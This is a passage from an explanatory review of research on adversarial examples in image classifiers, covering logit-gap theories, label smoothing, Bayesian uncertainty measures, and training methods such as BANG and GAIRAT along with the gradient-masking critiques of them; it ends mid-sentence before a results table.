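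The rates $\Gamma_j$ differ from image to image and have no simple formula. Cubuk and colleagues therefore made what physicists call a mean-field approximation, and replaced each rate by its average over the dataset. They also dropped every rival except the runner-up, because in more than 95 per cent of successful FGSM attacks with $\epsilon$ below 50, the second-ranked class was the first to catch up with the top one. (Other classes are often close too. Paiton and colleagues found several different wrong labels near a typical test image when they searched in many directions.)

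If $s$ is the average rate at which the attack closes the gap between the top two, an image changes label once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\Delta_{12}/s$. The adversarial error is then the share of images whose logit gap is smaller than $s\epsilon$:

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx P(\Delta_{12} \leq s\,\epsilon)$$

This approximation is cruder, but its predictions still correlated strongly with the true thresholds. It reduces a question about perturbations to counting the images with a small logit gap.

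### Why near ties are common

To answer that question, Cubuk and colleagues treated the logits as independent random numbers from the same distribution. Suppose there are ten classes and each logit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the highest logit is $r$, the gap is larger than $t$ when the other nine all lie below $r - t$. Any of the ten can be the highest, so

$$P(\Delta_{12} > t) = \int_t^1 10\,(r-t)^9\,dr = (1-t)^{10}.$$

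The chance of a gap below 0.01 is therefore $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 per cent. A similar calculation gives the gap between the first and third classes:

| Gap smaller than | First and second class | First and third class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 0.43% |
| 0.02 | 18.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.04 | 33.5% | 5.8% |

Doubling the threshold nearly doubles the chance of a near tie between the top two classes. It almost quadruples the chance that the third class is equally close, though that chance remains small.

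The same pattern appears for any smooth distribution of logits. Let $p$ be its density, $F$ the probability that a logit falls below a given value, and $N$ the number of classes. The density of gaps at exactly zero is

$$N(N-1)\int F(r)^{N-2}\,p(r)^2\,dr.$$

There are $N$ ways to choose the top class and $N-1$ to choose the runner-up. Both must have the value $r$, and the remaining $N-2$ logits must lie below it. The integral is always positive, so the density of the gap between the top two logits stays above zero as the gap shrinks. For the class ranked $j$th, another $j-2$ logits must fit inside the gap. Each does so with a probability roughly proportional to the gap's width, so the density is proportional to $\Delta_{1j}^{\,j-2}$.

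Real logits are not independent, because a picture that looks like a cat usually gets a fairly high score for "dog" too. Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless found that, near zero, the gaps between the top two logits in trained networks were distributed almost exactly like gaps between random numbers. For lower-ranked classes the density fell towards zero, as predicted, but the powers were usually not whole numbers for large $j$, which they attributed to correlations between the logits. They interpreted the results to mean that training is good at raising the right logit above the others but does little to prevent near ties.

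The theory is less successful with the least-likely-class attack. If that attack succeeded only by lifting the lowest of ten classes to the top, the formula would give an exponent of 9, far above the measured 1.8 to 2.5. A better explanation may be that the attack ignores the correct label. When the right class and a wrong one are nearly tied, the attack is about equally likely to favour either, so it turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. Adversarial error is a difference between two accuracies, so these changes cancel, and the term proportional to $\epsilon$ disappears. The next term is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, which gives an exponent of 2. FGSM always pushes against the correct label, so its changes do not cancel.

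### What the exponent leaves unexplained

An exponent near 1 doesn't require random logits. Let $f(0)$ be the density of logit gaps at zero. If it is positive and the density doesn't change abruptly, the share of gaps below a small value $a$ is about $f(0)\,a$, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Putting in $a = s\epsilon$ gives

$$\text{adversarial error} \approx f(0)\,s\,\epsilon.$$

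So $B$ is 1 and $A$ is $f(0)\,s$. The exponent can be slightly above 1, as on MNIST, when near ties are rare and the density rises as the gap widens.

Almost any classifier meets this condition. One that makes a few mistakes on test images will normally put the right class just ahead on some images and just behind on others. If a classifier's margins were all 100 times larger than those of a standard network, its exponent would still be 1, but $A$ would be 100 times smaller. The universal exponent is therefore compatible with both robust and fragile classifiers, so it can't explain why the perturbations are so small.

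The size of the perturbations depends on $A$, which contains the gradient. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes near ties one-tenth as common and the gradients ten times as steep, so $A$ stays the same. The number of near ties is therefore of little use without the gradient, which the mean-field step puts into a constant that the theory doesn't explain.

Cubuk and colleagues also concluded that neither depth nor high dimension is responsible for adversarial examples. They had direct evidence about depth, since linear models were vulnerable too. Their case against dimension is weaker, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that more pixels can make the gradient steeper, which would raise $A$ without changing the exponent.

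Another difficulty is that the power law describes only the images that are easiest to attack, those with the smallest logit gaps. Undefended networks also fail under attack on nearly all other images, including those for which the top class is far ahead, so a lack of uncertainty doesn't protect them. In the 2018 ICLR abstract of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk and colleagues no longer attributed adversarial examples primarily to uncertainty, but they kept the finding that logit gaps have a universal distribution.

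### Widening the gaps

If small logit gaps cause adversarial examples, training a network to produce larger ones should help. Cubuk and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the network's probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely (about 2.3 for ten classes), so the penalty is smaller for more confident answers.

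MNIST networks trained with $\lambda = 4.5$ had fewer small gaps, although the distribution of gaps near zero kept the same exponents. They also resisted white-box attacks better, in which the attacker uses the network's own gradients, but one of them lost 0.8 per cent in clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained with $\lambda = 3$ became more robust to the least-likely-class attack and kept its clean accuracy of 94 per cent.

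The penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks, which use perturbations made on another network. If the boundary had moved away from the images, those perturbations should usually have become less effective too. A network can reduce the entropy by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1, which widens every gap between them without moving the boundary.

This suggests that part of the white-box improvement was gradient masking. Masking usually occurs because the gradient vanishes when the network is very confident in the right answer. That can't explain the results with the least-likely-class attack, which uses the gradient of the loss for a class with almost no probability, and that gradient stays large. But the attack takes only one step, so it can still fail if the gradient changes direction along the way.

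Cubuk and colleagues then used a search algorithm to build thousands of small networks, trained each on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and looked for the most robust. Across 9,360 of these networks, accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with network size. Even among those with more than 85 per cent clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM varied by up to 22 percentage points. The best design from a second search, which used PGD, reached 50.1 per cent under PGD at 8/255 and 93.2 per cent on clean images, compared with 50.0 and 87.3 per cent for an earlier adversarially trained network. So design and training can change vulnerability considerably, even though the exponent hardly varies between networks.

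### Adversarial training makes the gaps smaller

Adversarial training is the most reliable defence known, and it makes networks less certain. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) compared the logits and gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the logit gaps, but it reduced the gradients of those gaps far more, so the ratio of gap to gradient rose and the boundary moved away from the images.

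Suppose a standard network gives an image a logit gap of 10, and the gap's gradient has length 20. With only two classes, the network is 99.995 per cent confident, and the boundary is 0.5 away. If a robust network gives the same image a gap of 1 with a gradient of length 0.5, it is only 73 per cent confident, but it is harder to fool because its boundary is 2 away.

Cross-entropy loss helps explain why the gaps shrink. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered, and the network gets more of them wrong. Confident mistakes produce a much higher loss. The loss is 4.6 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, but only 1.2 when it gives 0.3. A network that makes more errors can therefore reduce its loss by being less confident. Shafahi and colleagues found that training with stronger attacks shrank the logits further.

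The ratio of gap to gradient predicted the robustness of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network well. It predicted that 54.97 per cent of images would survive an FGSM attack at 8/255, and 56.22 per cent did. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, the prediction was much too low, at 56.73 per cent compared with a measured accuracy of 95.25 per cent. The perturbations allowed on MNIST are much larger, so a straight-line approximation is less accurate there.

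Shafahi and colleagues then reduced the gaps directly to see whether the gradients would shrink as well. They used label smoothing, which replaces the usual training target of 100 per cent for the correct class with a softer one. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.2, the target is 82 per cent for the correct class and 2 per cent for each of the others, which corresponds to a logit gap of 3.7. They tried this on MNIST with and without Gaussian noise added to the training images, and attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.3:

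| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 99.36% | 0.00% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.23% | 11.75% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% |

Label smoothing alone shrank the gradients a little, but it also shrank the gaps between logits, which cancelled the benefit. Combined with noise, it shrank the gradients sharply and aligned the gradients of different logits more closely. When two logits' gradients are aligned, a perturbation that lowers the correct class's logit also lowers the competing class's, so the gap between them is harder to close.

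The combination is less robust than it first appears. On CIFAR-10, a related method that penalises large logits and also uses noise had 52.30 per cent accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.84 per cent for adversarial training. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.94 per cent, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged that it was less robust than adversarial training against attacks that strong.

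### Does the size of the gap matter at all?

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that robust networks have smaller logit gaps. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack. The standard network's accuracy was 94.5 per cent on clean images and 0 per cent under attack, compared with 74.0 and 41.5 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's logit gaps were most often close to zero and seldom above 5, whereas the standard network's were spread around a much larger average.

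Comparing images within one network gives a different result. In the adversarially trained network, images with large gaps were much more likely to survive an attack. In the standard network, a large gap offered no such protection. We should expect this if the margin depends on the ratio of gap to gradient. When gradients are modest and fairly similar from image to image, the gap largely determines the distance to the boundary. When gradients are very steep, a small perturbation can close even a large gap.

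Smaller gaps between the top two answers may also explain a result on ImageNet. Cubuk and colleagues found that training on one-step adversarial examples protected networks against perturbations between 0.2 and 32 on the 255-step scale but gave little protection below 0.2. At 0.2, the standard network NASNet-A had a lower adversarial error than two adversarially trained networks. If adversarial training creates more near ties, tiny perturbations will change the network's answer on some images, even though most images have become harder to attack.

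Seguin and colleagues' most revealing experiment used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network's logits. The students saw only clean images, so any robustness had to come from the logits themselves. By altering the logits, the team could test which part of them carried it:

| What the student learned to reproduce | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
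|---|---|---|
| The robust teacher's logits | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Its top logit, with the others shuffled among the classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, after correcting the teacher's mistakes | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Its logit values, assigned to classes in a standard teacher's order | 87.86% | 0.00% |

The last student learned from targets with the same gaps as the robust teacher's, but it had no robustness. Robustness therefore depended on which classes the teacher ranked highly for each image, as well as on how far apart the scores were. The teacher's errors also helped. It had misclassified 19.6 per cent of the training images, and correcting those labels removed nearly all the robustness that remained after shuffling. Seguin and colleagues concluded that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to make a network robust.

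These results count against treating uncertainty as the cause of adversarial examples. Widening the gaps, as the theory suggests, had no significant effect on black-box attacks, and the most effective defense narrows them. The results don't contradict Cubuk and colleagues' formula, however, because it contains the gradient as well as the gap.

### How an uncertain network can be confidently wrong

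Networks often classify adversarial examples with very high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. This seems to conflict with an explanation based on uncertainty.

The conflict disappears if we follow an image along the attack. Suppose that there are two classes, the correct one leads by 5, and the gap shrinks by 50 for each unit of distance. These are the network's answers as the perturbation grows:

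| Length of perturbation | Lead of the correct class | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Correct, 99.3% confidence |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | Correct, 92.4% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Tie, 50% |
| 0.15 | −2.5 | Wrong, 92.4% |
| 0.2 | −5 | Wrong, 99.3% |

At the boundary, the network gives its top two classes equal probability. If the attack goes twice as far, the wrong class gets as much confidence as the right one had at the start. A perturbation of length 0.2 is still invisible in a CIFAR-10 image, so a person can't tell a marginal error from a confident one by looking.

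DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where confidence is low. FGSM uses the full perturbation allowed, and PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so both often end up deep inside the wrong class. High confidence in the error shows that the logits change quickly and that the attack went well past the boundary. In this example, the network's confidence falls below 90 per cent only within 0.044 of the boundary. The network is confident about both the original image and the adversarial one, and uncertain only about a thin layer of images between them.

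### Uncertainty about the weights

Bayesian researchers use "uncertainty" differently. While an ordinary network has a single set of weights, a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many sets that fit the training data to varying degrees, and it averages their predictions. If those predictions differ for an image, the training data don't determine how to classify it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and remains however much data the network is trained on.

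In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) separated the two with a quantity called mutual information:

$$\text{mutual information} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Suppose two sets of weights each give a digit a 50 per cent chance of being a 1 and a 50 per cent chance of being a 7. The average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If instead one set gives the digit a 100 per cent chance of being a 1 and the other gives it a 100 per cent chance of being a 7, the average prediction is still 50–50, but each separate prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.69. Cubuk and colleagues' logit gap can't distinguish these two cases because it comes from one set of weights.

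Smith and Gal expected adversarial examples to have high epistemic uncertainty. They reasoned from the manifold account that training data don't determine a network's behaviour off the manifold, so different weights should disagree about images there. They tested this on MNIST by blending pairs of digits. Blending the digits' autoencoder codes produced plausible but ambiguous digits, which had high entropy and low mutual information. Averaging the digits' pixels produced unnatural images, which had both high entropy and high mutual information.

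For images of cats and dogs, they approximated the distribution over weights with dropout, which switches off random units, and averaged 20 passes through the network. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates an adversarial image as more uncertain than a non-adversarial one, so guessing would score 0.5. For an iterative attack similar to PGD, mutual information scored 0.73 and entropy only 0.07. By entropy, then, the network was nearly always more certain about adversarial images than about non-adversarial ones.

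Smith and Gal also found "holes", regions far from any training image where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it labelled a "2". They suspected that dropout underestimates uncertainty and that a better approximation would close the holes.

### Attacks on Bayesian uncertainty

Smith and Gal pointed out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If the average prediction gives one of two classes 99 per cent, the mutual information is at most 0.056, while the maximum for two classes is 0.69. An attack that makes the whole collection of networks confident in the wrong answer therefore also keeps the mutual information too low to reveal the attack.

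In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018), Grosse, Smith and colleagues built an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a model give a wrong answer with more than 95 per cent confidence, without raising its uncertainty above that for the original input. Because the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks changes erratically from one input to the next, they ran the attack on a smoother model, a Gaussian process classifier. It succeeded on every input, although confidence often stopped just short of the target, at around 94.8 per cent. On most of the datasets, keeping uncertainty low required almost no extra perturbation. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of the resulting images with high confidence and low uncertainty.

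*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) later found errors in Smith and Gal's code. The code used statistics from the test images in its normalisation layers, cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, and applied softmax twice. With these errors corrected, neither entropy nor mutual information detected adversarial examples better than chance.

They found similar faults in other work on Bayesian robustness. One published MNIST network, trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), had a reported accuracy of 97.0 per cent under PGD. The attack had averaged the gradients of many sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of their average prediction, and very large logits had reduced many of those gradients to zero. A corrected attack reduced accuracy to 2.19 per cent.

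In their own tests, Feng and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with four methods, including HMC, which is slow but comes closest to the true distribution over weights. On MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of an HMC network from 99.26 to 0.57 per cent, and that of an ordinary network of the same design to 1.10 per cent. Averaging over many plausible sets of weights did not move the boundary away from the images.

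To test detection, they mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and let each network reject the ones it was most uncertain about. They averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50 per cent and perfect detection 87.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the three methods they tested scored between 20 and 23 per cent under PGD, well below chance, because the networks rejected clean images before attacked ones. This PGD attack was designed only to cause errors, and the low uncertainty was a by-product.

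HMC on MNIST was a partial exception. It scored 63 per cent, and 60 per cent when the attack also tried to reduce uncertainty. Smith and Gal's hope that better approximations would give better warnings may therefore have some basis, at least on an easy dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the corresponding scores were 48 and 41 per cent.

### Disagreement between separately trained networks

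*Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions* (Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, 2022) defines uncertainty as disagreement among several networks trained with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. An uncertainty region is a connected set of inputs on which at least two of these networks give different labels. This measure resembles epistemic uncertainty, but it uses only the final labels and a handful of networks. Two networks can disagree even when both have large logit gaps, and they can agree when both gaps are small.

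Shu and colleagues trained ten copies of LeNet on MNIST, with test errors between 1.2 and 3.5 per cent, and attacked the first. In one example, they used FGSM to make it classify a handwritten 1 as a 2. The first copy misclassified all the adversarial images, while the other nine misclassified none. When they used a different attack, NewtonFool, to make the same change, the other copies misclassified between 62 and 100 per cent of the images. Whether an adversarial example transfers can therefore depend on the attack, even between networks that differ only in their random seed.

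They also explored the space around these images. For each attack, they recorded the range over which each pixel varied, kept the pixels that varied most, and sampled 1,000 new images from the resulting box. These are the error rates for three of the boxes around the same digit:

| Attack used to make the box | Network attacked | The other nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.5% | 0% |
| NewtonFool | 0% | 0% to 100% |
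| Pointwise | 80.9% | 48% to 97.4% |

In the NewtonFool box, the attacked network made no errors, but five of the others misclassified more than half the samples. Each network has its own weak spots, and in some places all ten are weak. It is hard to judge how small the changes were because Shu and colleagues report some distances above 40. Two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart, so the distances must be on another scale.

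They proposed two conjectures to explain how networks can generalise well and still have adversarial examples. The first is that the regions of disagreement and shared error have zero probability, so test images never fall in them. Taken literally, this conflicts with their results. One of the ten networks misclassified 3.5 per cent of the clean test digits and another 1.2 per cent, so the two must disagree on at least 2.3 per cent of them.

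Their second conjecture is that the network's function is discontinuous at the edges of these regions. The label does jump at every decision boundary, but the logits of a LeNet change continuously. If two LeNets clearly disagree about an image, they therefore also disagree about every image close enough to it. So the regions have some thickness in every direction of pixel space. They may be very thin, but they can't be the lower-dimensional "cracks" that Shu and colleagues describe.

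Shu and colleagues suggested sending an image for further checks whenever the networks disagree. This would catch the FGSM images that fooled only one copy of LeNet, but miss images that all the networks misclassify in the same way. The random seed can't explain those shared errors, because each network had a different seed.

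## Boundaries that stall once examples are classified correctly

The errors that all ten copies of LeNet shared could come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, blamed the training procedure. A misclassified image produces a large loss, so training moves the decision boundary past it. Once the image is classified correctly, its loss shrinks and the remaining mistakes dominate the updates. The boundary therefore stays close to the image, and a small perturbation is enough to move the image back across it.

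Rozsa and colleagues called this evolutionary stalling. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* lists it among the main explanations for adversarial examples.

### How a correct answer loses its pull

The factor $1 - p_y$ in the cross-entropy gradient, which can hide the gradient from an attacker, also sets how strongly training pushes up the correct class's logit. An image whose correct class has a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while an image at 0.1 has a weight of 0.9, which is 90 times as much. In a batch of 64 images with 60 at 0.99 and four at 0.1, the 60 have a combined weight of 0.6 and the four have 3.6.

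An image keeps pulling on the boundary after crossing it. With two classes, an image exactly on the boundary has a probability of 0.5 and pulls with the same weight. The pull fades as the logit gap grows, reaching 0.01 at a gap of about 4.6. It reaches zero only through rounding, so "stalling" here means slowing down.

An example with a weak pull can still have a large margin. At a gap of 4.6, the boundary is 2.3 away if the gap's gradient with respect to the input has length 2, and 0.23 away if it has length 20. Stalling therefore leaves a small margin only if this gradient is also large.

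Support vector machines show that a boundary doesn't end up close to the data just because correctly classified images have little influence on training. A training image has no effect on an SVM once its score is far enough on the right side, which is a more extreme form of stalling than cross-entropy produces. Yet an SVM can find the widest-margin boundary between classes that a flat boundary can separate, because it also penalises long weight vectors and so can't reach the required score just by making the score steeper.

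### Rebalancing the gradients

If correctly classified images pull too weakly, an obvious remedy is to amplify them. Rozsa and colleagues' training method, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), does this separately in each layer. Let $\kappa_i$ be the gradient of image $i$'s loss with respect to the layer's output, and let $r_i$ be its length divided by that of the longest such gradient in the batch. BANG multiplies the image's contribution to the layer's weight update by

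$$\eta_i = \left(\frac{1}{r_i}\right)^{b\,(1 - r_i)},$$

where $b$ is the balancing parameter. The update for the layer's weights $w$, over a batch of $N$ images, is then based on

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}_i}{\partial w}.$$

The constant $\beta$ only adjusts the learning rate. BANG passes the unscaled gradients down to the next layer, so the extra computation is negligible. BANG also needs no adversarial images.

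Suppose an image's gradient is one-tenth of the batch maximum and $b$ is 0.8. The exponent is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and $10^{0.72}$ is about 5.2. Smaller gradients get a much larger boost:

| Gradient as a share of the batch maximum | Multiplied by | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 38 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 250 | 0.25 |

For the two images above, at the final layer of a two-class network, BANG would reduce the 90-to-1 imbalance to about 2.6 to 1. In the batch of 64, the 60 confident images would have a combined weight of about 21, compared with 3.6 for the four mistakes. So when most answers are right, BANG gives most of the influence to images the network has already learned.

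It also keeps raising their logits long after ordinary training would have slowed. This may push the boundary away, or it may only scale up all the logits, which would leave the boundary in place.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rozsa and colleagues tested BANG on two small networks, LeNet on MNIST and a five-layer network on CIFAR-10. In early runs, BANG made LeNet overfit and become very confident even when it was wrong. The researchers therefore added a dropout layer to both networks, for standard training as well as BANG. On CIFAR-10, where each batch contains more mistakes, they also halved the balancing parameter for misclassified images.

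For each dataset, they trained one network at each of the 169 points on a grid of $b$ and $\beta$ values. They attacked every correctly classified test image with FGSM and with hot/cold, a method from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). Hot/cold sets a target change for each logit, which is positive for a chosen wrong class (the "hot" class), negative for the current class (the "cold" class) and zero for the rest. It then propagates these targets back through the network to find which pixels to change. It uses derivatives of the logits, although Rozsa and colleagues call it non-gradient-based. It doesn't use the gradient of the loss, so it still works when that gradient is zero. In the BANG tests, the hot class was always the class the network ranked second.

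Each attack picked one direction and moved the image along it until the label changed, with no limit except the valid pixel range. A "success" could therefore be a plainly visible change. These are the results for a standard network on each dataset, the reported BANG network that best resisted FGSM, and the most accurate reported BANG network. Sizes are average $\ell_\infty$ norms of the perturbations on the 255-step scale:

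| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | FGSM size | Hot/cold success | Hot/cold size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.16% | 90.33% | 40.5 | 99.53% | 122.6 |
| MNIST, BANG, best against FGSM | 99.11% | 1.52% | 4.2 | 97.68% | 203.5 |
| MNIST, BANG, most accurate | 99.32% | 4.45% | 8.2 | 98.95% | 147.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 79.59% | 96.52% | 4.1 | 98.97% | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, BANG, best against FGSM | 79.26% | 34.27% | 4.1 | 95.94% | 55.5 |
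| CIFAR-10, BANG, most accurate | 80.43% | 45.94% | 2.0 | 96.20% | 77.3 |

The hot/cold attack succeeded on 94 to 99 per cent of images across all the listed BANG networks. The small gains in clean accuracy are weak evidence of improvement, because they are the best of many single runs compared with two standard networks.

Rozsa and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to 1,000 test images from each dataset, making 1,000 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. On MNIST, the strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 100 steps, changed the label of about 20 per cent of copies for the standard network and 3 per cent for a BANG network. On CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 40, the figures were 46.0 and 39.1 per cent.

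### Did BANG move the boundary?

The drop in FGSM's success is the most striking result but the weakest evidence. Rozsa and colleagues report that almost every failed FGSM attack on MNIST, and most of those on CIFAR-10, failed because the loss gradient was zero for every pixel. This is gradient masking, which BANG would be expected to cause because it tends to produce very confident networks.

The perturbation sizes also suggest that most attacks failed because FGSM lacked a usable gradient. Because the attack had no size limit, moving the boundary outwards should mainly have made successful perturbations larger. On MNIST they became five to ten times smaller, and most attacks stopped working. Presumably FGSM still had a usable gradient only for the images the network was least certain about, which are often close to the boundary. An easy check would have been to divide the logits by a constant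 before computing the gradient, as Croce and Hein later did with another defence.

The hot/cold method gives better support because it doesn't depend on the gradient of the loss. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes of 48 to 77 steps for the BANG networks, compared with 18 to 22 for the standard ones. The altered images also looked less like the originals, as measured by a similarity score that aligns two images and then compares their structure, with identical images scoring 1. With BANG, the average score for hot/cold examples fell from about 0.96 to between 0.80 and 0.90 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.64 on MNIST.

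But these sizes are only loose upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, hot/cold needed changes averaging 18 steps, while FGSM needed only 4. If BANG makes the logits curve more, a direction computed once at the original image will point less directly at the boundary, and the attack will need a larger change even if the boundary hasn't moved. Testing with an attack that recomputes its direction as it goes could show whether BANG moved the boundary or only made the logits curve more.

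The noise test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the result. By Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, a fall in the error rate from 20 to 3 per cent would mean that the margin had slightly more than doubled. That is a real improvement on MNIST, but still far from robustness, and the noise was far too strong to be imperceptible. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was small.

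Rozsa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with BANG after standard training, but these networks did not become as robust as those trained with BANG from the start. This result is awkward for the hypothesis. If the boundary had stalled only because correctly classified images contributed too little gradient, amplifying their gradients should have moved it again. The paper gives no figures for this result, and the fine-tuning may have been too short or too gentle. Another possibility is that early training determines which features a network relies on, and that amplifying gradients later can't undo that.

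The standard networks' behaviour under noise during training is mixed evidence too. LeNet became steadily more stable before levelling off at about 20 per cent, while the CIFAR-10 network didn't improve. Noise tests show only indirectly where the boundary is, and later experiments tracked margins directly.

### Criticism without a re-test

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) criticised both the hypothesis and the experiments. They pointed out that BANG's tests used weak single-step attacks, which a network can resist by becoming less linear without becoming more robust. They also thought the overfitting and the dropout added to counter it made the results harder to interpret.

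Rozsa and colleagues wanted training to create flatter regions around each image. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor objected on theoretical grounds that, for a class region of fixed volume, a flatter shape brings the boundary closer. A slab measuring 10 × 10 × 0.1 has the same volume as a ball of radius 1.34, but the centre of the slab is only 0.05 from its surface. Their geometry is right, but they probably misread the proposal. Rozsa and colleagues seem to call a region flat when the network's output hardly changes within it, and a ball can be flat in that sense.

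Nobody appears to have published a test of BANG against PGD, AutoAttack or any other iterative attack. Two of its three creators, Rozsa and Boult, soon tried a different explanation, arguing in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019) that attacks exploit the way a ReLU's output keeps growing as its input moves beyond anything in the training data. They replaced the ReLU with a tent-shaped unit whose output returns to zero on both sides. They tested the resulting networks with PGD and five other attacks but didn't include BANG in the comparison.

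Averaged over the six attacks, their larger CIFAR-10 tent network was 73.5 per cent accurate, compared with 41.8 per cent for adversarial training, but one of the six attacks reduced the tent network's accuracy to 23.65 per cent.

### Giving more weight to images near the boundary

Later work on adversarial training also used the idea that some training images shape the boundary more than others. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed GAIRAT, which gives images more weight the closer they are to the boundary.

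Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave a diagnosis that is nearly the reverse of evolutionary stalling. As adversarial training proceeds, more and more images become "guarded", so the attack no longer fools the network on them. They argued that these images overwhelm the few that remain "attackable", and that the network then overfits. In their tests, an adversarially trained network's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 51.96 per cent at its best checkpoint but only 46.73 per cent at the end of training.

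Each diagnosis could be right in its own setting. In standard training, most images end up with a confidence near 1 and contribute very little to the updates. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, particularly about the perturbed images they train on. An image with a confidence of 0.65 still has a weight of 0.35, so guarded images can dominate the updates when they are a large majority.

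Cross-entropy already gives harder images more weight, so it may seem unnecessary to add a second weighting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues answered that adversarial training teaches a network to avoid large losses on perturbed images, which makes the size of the loss a poor guide to an image's importance. GAIRAT instead counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network. If that number is $k$ and the attack may take at most $K$ steps, the weight is

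$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2k/K)\big)}{2},$$

which GAIRAT then rescales within each batch. For an initial period, all images have equal weight, because the boundary is still too poorly formed for the step count to mean much.

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives GAIRAT's settings as $\lambda = -1$ and $K = 10$. With these settings, an image that the network misclassifies without any attack gets a weight of almost 1. The weight falls to 0.5 for an image that the attack needs four steps to fool the network on, and to 0.018 for one that needs six. An image that is still classified correctly after all ten steps gets about 0.000006, so GAIRAT practically removes it from training.

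On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT seemed to work well. At the best checkpoints, accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 51.96 to 57.81 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. However, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT defended better against some attacks than others.

### The hidden weakness of GAIRAT

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) shows that multiplying the logits by 10 inside the attack lowers the accuracy of this defence (GAIRAT) under 20-step PGD from 53.76 to 43.89 per cent. A stronger version of the attack, with five random starts, reduced it to 43.27 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training had a worst result of about 46 per cent, and rescaling its logits in the same way weakened the attack. Running PGD for 200 steps had not exposed GAIRAT's problem, so Hitaj and colleagues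 called it a subtle form of gradient masking.

They attributed the attack's success to stronger gradients. That can't be the whole explanation, because $\ell_\infty$ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A better gradient direction is a more likely reason. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1, the runner-up has 0.9 and eight other classes have 0. Softmax gives the runner-up only 24 per cent of the wrong classes' total probability, so the attack works mostly on raising classes that are far behind. With the logits multiplied by 10, the runner-up's share is 99.9 per cent, and the attack concentrates on the gap that is easiest to close.

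Fakorede and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on GAIRAT and on MAIL, a similar method that weights images by how far the correct class's probability is ahead of its closest rival's. These are the accuracies of two networks on CIFAR-10:

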